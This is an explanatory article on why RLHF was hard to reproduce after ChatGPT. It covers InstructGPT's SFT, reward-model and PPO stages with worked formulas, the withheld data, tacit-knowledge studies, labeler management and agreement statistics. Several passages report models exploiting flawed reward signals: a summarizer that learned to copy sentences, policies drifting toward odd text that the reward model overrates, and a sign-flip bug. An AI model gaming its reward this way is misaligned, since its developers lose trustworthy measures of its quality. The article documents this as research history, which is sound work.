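# Reproducing RLHF after publication: the published method, the human preference data and the know-how behind it

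## What is RLHF, and how much of it had been published?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can recognize it. Chat assistants are the best-known example. A large language model starts as a base model, trained on a huge body of internet text to predict the next word. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a usable assistant.

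RLHF drew most of the attention paid to post-training after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI highlighted the technique as crucial to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI researchers had by then been publishing papers on it for five years. Yet Lambert, who has trained several openly released models, describes open groups "struggling to reproduce or even know of basic closed techniques" as a common theme of the years that followed.

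### One prompt through the three stages

OpenAI's fullest account of RLHF before ChatGPT was *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes InstructGPT, a family of assistants that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI posted the paper on its site in January 2022 and as a public preprint that March. The method has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

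In a sample OpenAI published, GPT-3 responds to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with similar requests, such as explaining gravity, relativity or the big bang to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts how the text would continue on a random webpage, and a webpage with one such exercise may well have others. InstructGPT's answer to the same prompt begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw."

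In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, a labeler, someone the developer pays to write or compare answers, writes a good answer to a prompt. Training then continues much as before, by next-word prediction, but on the prompt followed by the labeler's answer. The model learns to imitate these answers, and after some thousands of examples it responds to a request by fulfilling it.

The paper includes some practical know-how even for this simple stage. By the usual statistical test, the model began to overfit (memorize its examples) after a single pass through them. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for 16 passes because people preferred the results.

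**The reward model.** The fine-tuned model now writes several answers to the moon prompt, and a labeler ranks them. Suppose one answer says that astronauts flew up in a rocket, walked around and came home, and another explains how the lunar module separated from the command module. Both are true, but the labeler ranks the first one higher because a six-year-old would understand it.

The reward model learns to predict such choices. It is a language model whose last layer, the one that picks words, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number, the score. To get from scores to choices it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in statistics for contests between pairs:

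$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one (the loser). The reward model gives an answer the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rocket answer scores 1.5 and the lunar-module answer 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the model gives a probability of about 77% that a labeler will prefer the rocket answer. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probability. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

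Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of human comparisons, $E$ is the average over that set, and $K$ is the number of answers that a labeler ranked for one prompt. With the scores above, the moon comparison has a loss of 0.26. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the loss would have been 1.46, and training would have pushed the scores strongly toward the reverse order.

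The fraction in front of the average divides by the number of pairs in a ranking. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, because each answer is paired with $K-1$ others and multiplying $K$ by $K-1$ counts every pair twice. OpenAI's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time, so one ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, which makes ranking an efficient way to collect data.

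The 36 comparisons from a prompt overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The reward model then needs to process each answer only once, and a batch of 64 prompts can contain up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons.

**Reinforcement learning with PPO.** In the last stage the labelers drop out. The model receives the moon prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, then changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. It does this in small steps, 256,000 prompt-and-answer rounds in all. The quantity it tries to raise is:

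$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\big]$$

The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, with parameters $\phi$. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, now frozen. The first average is over prompts and the answers that the policy currently writes to them.

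Without the term in $\beta$, training would only maximize the reward model's score. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm in that term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the SFT model, and $\beta$ (0.02 for InstructGPT) sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose training has made the rocket answer 22,000 times as probable as it was, which over 30 words is a factor of about 1.4 per word. The logarithm is 10, so the penalty is 0.2, leaving 1.3 of the answer's score of 1.5. Now suppose the policy produces some odd text that the reward model happens to score at 2.0, and that the logarithm there is 60. The penalty is 1.2, which leaves 0.8, less than the rocket answer's 1.3.

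Ouyang and colleagues added the term in $\gamma$ because, after the first RLHF runs, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They mixed ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data ($D_{pretrain}$) back in and rewarded the policy for still predicting it well. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8. This reversed most of the decline, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. The paper gives these settings and many others, including learning rates and batch sizes, but a working PPO program depends on further choices that it does not mention.

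### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that a particular model wrote. As PPO changes the policy, the policy starts writing kinds of answers that no labeler compared, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. The KL penalty limits the effects of this problem but doesn't remove its cause. The direct remedy is on-policy preference data, meaning comparisons between answers from a recent version of the model being trained.

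In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues measured how much it helps to collect fresh comparisons during training. They applied RLHF to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. In one version, the reward model learned only from answers by the original model. In the other, labelers kept comparing fresh answers during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 more times. On one of the summarization tasks, people preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. On the easier task of continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, the fresh comparisons made no visible difference.

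These results suggest that a comparison dataset is most useful to the developer whose model wrote the answers and less useful to others who download it, though one task each way is thin evidence for a general rule. InstructGPT was only partly on-policy, because Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from SFT models and some from PPO models.

### How much data, and what it bought

| Stage | What labelers supplied | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From OpenAI's customers |
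|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The first row slightly overstates the dataset's size, because Ouyang and colleagues made several training examples from one labeler-written instruction by varying the sample cases that went with it. The second row understates the amount of data, because the ranking for each prompt contains 6 to 36 pairs. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers discarded. About 40 contractors produced all this data.

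Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175B InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of cases, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a carefully chosen set of examples. The SFT model is a better baseline for judging whether comparisons and PPO add anything to plain imitation, and InstructGPT beat the 175B SFT model about 73% of the time.

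The judges were the same contractors whose preferences the model had been trained on, which could have biased the result. The researchers also asked a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI ran the test itself, however, using prompts from its own customers.

Training the 175B model with PPO took only 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for 24 hours), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, describes the procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Judging by compute alone, anyone with a good base model should have been able to reproduce it.

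### What outsiders had in November 2022

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to produce better summaries. The InstructGPT paper closely follows the 2019 and 2020 work and credits it as the source of its method. A careful reader could assemble the losses, the KL penalty, the order of the stages and most of the settings from these four papers.

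Code was scarcer. Ziegler and colleagues released theirs, with some of the human labels, but the public version ran only on a 124-million-parameter model, while their main experiments had used one with 774 million. It also covered only the variant without fresh comparisons, which had done worse at summarizing.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six families of language models to see what their makers had disclosed. It finds 179,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project and 16,900 comparisons of long answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project. Neither set covers the mix of requests that people bring to an assistant.

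Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI researchers, came closer. In 2022 it released about 160,000 comparisons, not far below the lower estimate for InstructGPT. Labelers had open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at each turn. One part of the collection covers helpfulness. For the other part, on harmlessness, labelers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and marked the more harmful reply. Outsiders could not download the models that produced the replies, so the data was off-policy for them from the start.

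Public collections of academic language tasks, rewritten as instructions, were no substitute either. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. Both models performed slightly worse than the one trained on OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of cases and to the T0 model in 79%.

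OpenAI kept back the following:

- InstructGPT's demonstrations, its rankings and the customers' prompts. Chalkidis finds no published preference data for any model in the GPT series.
- The weights, that is, the trained parameters, of GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Customers reached the models only through OpenAI's own service. Without the weights they could not inspect the models or run a PPO stage of their own on them.
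- The exact method behind the models on sale. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement says that these were updated versions, trained on the same feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method" which a later publication would describe. Someone who reproduced the paper perfectly would have ended up near the product and not quite at it.
- The training details of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI published no paper. Chalkidis lists the InstructGPT paper as the documentation for that whole generation of models.
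- Nearly everything about the training of GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. According to Chalkidis, its report mentions additional comparisons by labelers and some synthetic ones aimed at invented facts, with no word on how many there were or who the labelers were.

### Know-how that papers do not carry

Even a complete release might have left outsiders without tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without having written it down and pass on mainly by working together. In the classic case study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and a considerable literature on it soon appeared. Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later the North American laboratories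 from which they had learned. Nobody he spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there.

Often the experts could not have written down the missing knowledge, because they did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American group used aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Missing know-how can delay replication for decades. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western physicists took until 1999 to repeat measurements on sapphire that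 Russian colleagues had made about 20 years earlier, and attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not been passed on.

Some scientists in the laser study also kept secrets, which complicates any comparison with RLHF. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. An outsider can hardly tell a fact that someone is hiding from a skill that nobody has managed to put into words. Collins also qualified his finding. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser on its own, and he noted a later article so detailed that it listed part numbers, though the one group he knew to be working from it had begun by telephoning the authors.

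OpenAI's lead could have come from its recipe, its data or its experience. If it came from the recipe, the papers left out important steps, and outsiders should have caught up once somebody published those steps and working code. Data is the more likely explanation if a newcomer could catch up with the published method and enough money to buy comparisons of its own model's answers, no matter who worked there. Lambert estimates that the sums open groups could not afford were between $100,000 and $1 million, which is little for a large company.

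If experience was what other teams lacked, those with the papers, the code and the budget would still lose months to mistakes that the leading laboratories had already made, and hiring people from those laboratories would shorten the delay. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, one of its authors was already at Anthropic and another had left to run his own research center. The three explanations are hard to separate in practice, because collecting good comparisons takes experience, and a dataset reflects some of the judgment of the people who supervised its collection.

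## What did the laboratories have to learn about managing labelers?

Each comparison records one paid person's choice, often made in a few minutes and following someone else's instructions, but the reward model's loss treats it as a fact about which answer is better. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers found that labelers' choices could differ a good deal from what the researchers wanted. Over their next three projects, they worked out how to hire, train and check labelers.

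### The summarizer that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues bought their comparisons from Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages labelers for AI developers. For each question, a labeler saw one text and picked the best of four answers. The researchers explained the task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. For Reddit posts, they defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information that was not in the post.

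Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It then slipped these benchmark questions in among the real ones it sent to freelancers, and removed those who did badly on them.

Afterwards the researchers measured how often two people chose the same answer. With four answers, random picking gives 25% agreement. In the main text, they report agreeing with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment task (choosing the happiest continuation of a story) and 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. In the appendix, they give those same figures for agreement between labelers, and 44% and 38% for agreement between authors and labelers. Two authors agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on either task, so even people who had designed the task together often disagreed. By either set of figures, authors and labelers agreed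 much less often than that.

The trained summarizer is an example of what could go wrong. It copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news.

Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the summarizer's Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But accuracy alone did not explain why labelers also ranked copied sentences above human writing. The researchers suspected that labelers were saving time by mainly checking whether a sentence appeared in the source. If so, the reward model had learned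 to predict which summaries would pass that quick check, and PPO had then trained the summarizer to write them.

### From live collection to batches

The researchers blamed live data collection for letting this go unnoticed. Labelers preferred the summaries when the model was trained with fresh comparisons, but collecting them meant running labeling, reward-model training and PPO at the same time, and Scale had to return answers fast enough to keep the run going. By the time Scale identified a careless labeler, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model. Data quality could decline for a long time, and the researchers often noticed only after a training run had ended.

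Live collection also weakened Scale's benchmark questions, which contained answers from the original model. At first they looked just like the real questions, but as PPO changed the policy, the real questions began to look different, so a labeler could in principle have told which ones were tests.

Debugging was also harder, because a fault in any one part broke the whole process. A programming error once flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers were following instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model, now rewarded for low ratings, learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep, and the labelers could not stop the run. The researchers later suggested something like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

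Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future comparisons in batches. They would gather a large set of comparisons, train the reward model on them, then freeze the model and run PPO. The next batch would compare answers from the new policy. The comparisons become somewhat outdated as the policy changes during each PPO run, but the team has time to find bad labels before the reward model trains on them, and engineers can work on one part at a time. Meta later collected comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 models.

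### Training the labelers

OpenAI made this change in its next summarization project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a small number of labelers, discussed disagreements with them, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. These labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid them by the hour, regardless of output.

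New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement. During the main work, 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool that other labelers also answered, so the researchers could find disagreements and discuss them with the labelers involved. The researchers also kept in touch with labelers through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional one-to-one video calls. They dismissed the weakest performers.

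The researchers also changed the task by having labelers read each summary and write down what they thought it meant before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would have resolved without noticing.

On summaries from one of the models, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so chance agreement is 50%. The paper's main text reports the 77% figure, but it covers only that subset, which the researchers used because they had labeled the most examples of it. Across all the data that trained the reward model, they estimate that labelers agreed with them 73% of the time. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

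One of the hard pairs summarized a post by a woman who was nervous about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother to help her. The first summary mentioned doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, but she had not exactly expressed doubts about trying on dresses, so it was slightly inaccurate. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. They had to decide how much a small inaccuracy matters compared with a large omission, so more care would not have settled the disagreement.

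The project produced much better summaries than its predecessor, but Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and changed the algorithm, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better labeling. Some of their findings suggest that strictness about individual labels mattered less than one would expect. The reward model got worse when they dropped labels that labelers had given with low confidence, and leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement did not help either.

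The researchers also found that, on news articles, their labelers still preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. They reviewed 143 of these comparisons and examined the 20 in which the preference was strong. In 13 of those, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. Some of what looked like laziness among labelers in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgment of bad human summaries.

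### Ten minutes for one comparison

Checking facts is harder than judging a summary, because the evidence is not all on the page. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a model that searched the web and answered questions with references. They asked labelers to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, rather than to research whether the answer was true. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a claim is supported than on the result of their own research.

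The full procedure had seven steps. A labeler read the question, read the first answer, rated its sources and marked how well each claim was supported. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several points and gave an overall rating. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, even though most of the steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours.

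Only the overall rating went into training. The researchers tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Any value the extra steps had must have come mostly from making the labeler look closely before choosing.

Nakano and colleagues began with 10 contractors from Upwork, who supplied about a quarter of the data, and added 46 through a vendor called Surge AI. Most had a university degree. Each candidate did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. The researchers and all the labelers also completed the same set of about 100 tasks. Researchers agreed with labelers 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data, so their tastes counted as much as those of the other 51 combined. In a survey, the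 researchers asked contractors which shortcuts they had found to work faster.

### The instructions behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT's labelers again needed broader judgment, since customers asked for anything from baby names to legal explanations. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates before hiring them. They measured how often a candidate agreed with researchers on which texts were sensitive (for example, toxic, sexual, violent or political) and on how to rank several answers. They also graded the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final selection subjectively.

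OpenAI kept its team of labelers for InstructGPT small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the task full-time. The researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one person each.

The labelers selected by this test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may not have judged the same answers, and the test was partly meant to find people who would notice harmful content. Still, the figures provide no evidence that screening made labelers more consistent.

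Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt from their labeling instructions. They asked labelers to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each quality. A helpful answer is clear, does not ramble, addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer corrects a false premise. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she did not, rather than that the reason is unclear. A harmless answer avoids abuse, bad practical advice and help with illegal activity.

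These qualities can conflict, and the order of priority changed during the project. In the published excerpt, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come before helpfulness. A labeler may rank the more helpful answer first if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law, therapy or lending. In borderline cases, labelers are to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

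That excerpt, however, comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user first. Doing otherwise would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the researchers had not decided how to do that. They worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests, and that different applications would need different limits. An outsider who hired 40 people and gave them the published text would therefore have collected different preferences from the ones that trained InstructGPT.

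The researchers also rewrote instructions that had confused labelers, and revised the questions as they learned what they wanted to measure. At first they asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful." To answer, labelers had to speculate about how a customer would use the text, so the researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group.

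Even a reasonable instruction could have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this had caused InstructGPT's habit of hedging. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball.

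Developers did not have to define quality in such detail. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) told labelers on his own project that "helpful" meant whichever answer they personally found more useful, and had them mark the strength of their preference on a slider from 1 to 8.

### Anthropic's lighter touch

Anthropic had made much the same choice on a large scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let labelers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one they had checked more intensively.

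Anthropic collected most of the data through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where it recruited experienced workers in the United States. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing, assuming that people who held sophisticated and varied conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They invited the workers they liked to a Slack channel and kept working with them. They never selected workers by agreement rate. They also hired people on Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful work, but the Mechanical Turk workers, paid by the task, were much faster.

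When the researchers eventually compared their own choices with the labelers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor next to OpenAI's figures. They also knew that labelers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though labelers had been told that lying isn't helpful and could have checked a link by clicking it.

The models still improved. Labelers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. In the last phase, they updated the model roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected comparisons on each new version.

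Bai and colleagues most clearly regretted how they had designed the harmlessness task. Each conversation continued from the reply the labeler had marked as more harmful, so the data contained many examples of a conversation getting worse and few of an assistant handling one well. They believed this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have labelers choose the better reply.

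They had at least avoided asking labelers to judge both qualities at once. A later experiment in *Safe RLHF* (2023) supports that decision. Labelers who judged the two qualities separately agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. With separate questions, labelers don't have to weigh one quality against the other, but somebody still has to do so when combining the two scores in training.

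### What does 73% agreement mean?

The table collects the agreement rates from the five projects. For 2019 it uses the figures in the appendix.

| Project | Labeler's choice | Labelers with each other | Labelers with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Reddit summaries (2019) | Best of 4 | 46% | 38% |
| Reddit summaries, all training data (2020) | Better of 2 | 72% | 73% |
| WebGPT (2021) | Better of 2, ties allowed | 73% | 74% |
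| InstructGPT (2022) | Ranking of several | 72.6% (screened), 77.3% (unscreened) | Not given |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Better of 2 | Not given | About 63% |

Agreement rates for choosing among four answers and between two are not directly comparable, because chance agreement is 25% with four and 50% with two. One rough correction is to divide the agreement above chance by the gap between chance and perfect agreement. On that scale, agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 17% in 2019 to 46% in 2020, and Anthropic's 63% becomes 26%.

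An agreement of 73% sounds as if a quarter of the labels were wrong, but two people also disagree when only one of them is mistaken. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeler finds it with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.73)-1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

Each labeler is then right about 84% of the time. If three people label the same pair and the majority decides, the result is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

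$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

Three mediocre labels would make one good one, at three times the price. This calculation assumes that all labelers are equally good, that all pairs are equally hard and that labelers make mistakes independently of one another.

Stiennon and colleagues happened to collect data that can test this. Their labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on the pairs with enough shared labels. If the researchers were about as reliable as a labeler, the formula predicts that a majority of three labelers would agree with them 78% of the time, close to the actual 77%.

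That is encouraging, because the independence assumption could easily have failed. If 46% of pairs were obvious to everybody and the other 54% were toss-ups, labelers would still agree 73% of the time, but a majority of three would be no more accurate than one person, because the majority of three random guesses is also random.

A bias that all the labelers share does more damage, and the test above cannot detect it if the researchers share it too. Suppose that in 20% of pairs every labeler wrongly picks an answer for a superficial reason, such as its confident prose or copied sentences, and that on the remaining pairs they err independently. Labelers with the same 73% agreement would then each be right only 63% of the time overall. A majority of three would be right about 70% of the time instead of 93%, and adding more labelers could not raise that above 80%. The bias also increases the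 agreement rate, because the labelers all give the same wrong answer on the pairs it affects.

Reward models learn from thousands of single labels, so random mistakes seem to partly cancel out. This helps to explain why one label per pair was usually enough for OpenAI. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the labelers whose choices it was trained on.

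Combining labels from many people does not remove the habits they share. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The models therefore learned mostly preferences that the labelers shared, presumably including any shared errors.

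Anthropic's reward model made some mistakes of this sort. In one test, it compared two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing the answer, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The model scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues point out that a person had written both replies, whereas the model had learned only from machine-written ones, so labelers' taste for fluent answers may not fully explain the error.

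### How much of this could an outsider learn from the papers?

By the spring of 2022, a newcomer could read a good deal about managing labelers. The papers reported where the laboratories recruited, how they paid, how they tested candidates and roughly how often people agreed. They explained why to collect data in batches and why to let a labeler write down an interpretation before comparing. They also described failures, including the summarizer that learned to copy and the problems with Anthropic's harmlessness data.

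The laboratories were much less specific about the standard labelers should apply. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance and admitted that there were no firm rules for trading them off. "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website," they told labelers. Ouyang and colleagues ended their advice on trade-offs by asking labelers to use their best judgment. Labelers had to learn the rest of the standard from examples the researchers had labeled and from the researchers' answers in chat rooms and video calls. A newcomer could not reconstruct those examples and answers from a description of the procedure.

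Even the researchers had to work out what they wanted by talking to one another. In the summarization project, they agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the pair, but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Some of that increase may have come from people giving way to a persuasive colleague. Either way, the labelers had to learn the standard that came out of those discussions. The laser builders Collins studied had similarly depended on personal contact.

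Anthropic's researchers gave labelers little guidance, got poor agreement and still trained a good assistant, which is the best argument against overstating the importance of knowing how to manage labelers. But some of them had worked on earlier projects. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper, had also co-written the 2019 study with Ziegler, and Amodei had worked on the 2020 summarization project. At OpenAI, Jeff Wu co-wrote all four papers from the copying summarizer to InstructGPT. A team without such people could copy Anthropic's relaxed procedure, but it would have had less experience for judging which checks it could safely leave out.

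## How hard was the training algorithm to reproduce from the papers?

RLHF was hard to reproduce even before anyone applied it to language models. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding the 2017 game-playing system by Christiano and colleagues. He expected this side project to take three months, an estimate he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight.

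Some of the delay came from other commitments, but Rahtz also underestimated the debugging. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple test task took four times as long as writing it. One bug delayed him by a couple of months. He used the game's images to train both the player and the network that predicted human choices, but forgot to normalize them (rescale them to a standard range) for the second. That network's accuracy looked fine throughout, and he found the mistake almost by accident.

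He also discovered he had misapplied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When he fixed this, training stopped working altogether, although the network's accuracy again looked the same. Late in the project he reran a job that had succeeded and found his settings worked only one time in three. Computing cost him about $850. He advised people building a larger system not to write the reinforcement-learning part themselves, because they would never know whether a failure came from that part or from the rest.

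### What PPO has to keep track of

The program is more complicated for language models because PPO works with four models at once: the policy, the reward model, the frozen SFT model and a value model. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the value model predicts the reward the finished answer will get. If the answer gets a higher reward than predicted, the tokens that led to it have a positive advantage $A_t$, and PPO makes them more probable.

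PPO uses each batch of answers for several updates. To stop the policy from moving too far on old answers, it compares each token's probability now with its probability when the policy wrote it:

$$\text{objective} = E_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{token}_t)}{\pi_{\text{when written}}(\text{token}_t)}$$

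$\varepsilon$ is usually set to 0.2, so once a good token has become 1.2 times as probable as it was, making it more probable brings no further gain. This probability ratio and the KL penalty both depend on computing the probability of the same text several times, so a small inconsistency between those computations can spoil training.

### Five details and what they break

Two projects led by the engineer Shengyi Huang listed such details. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 program. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 summarizer and listed 25 details. They got many of them from the code OpenAI had released rather than from its papers.

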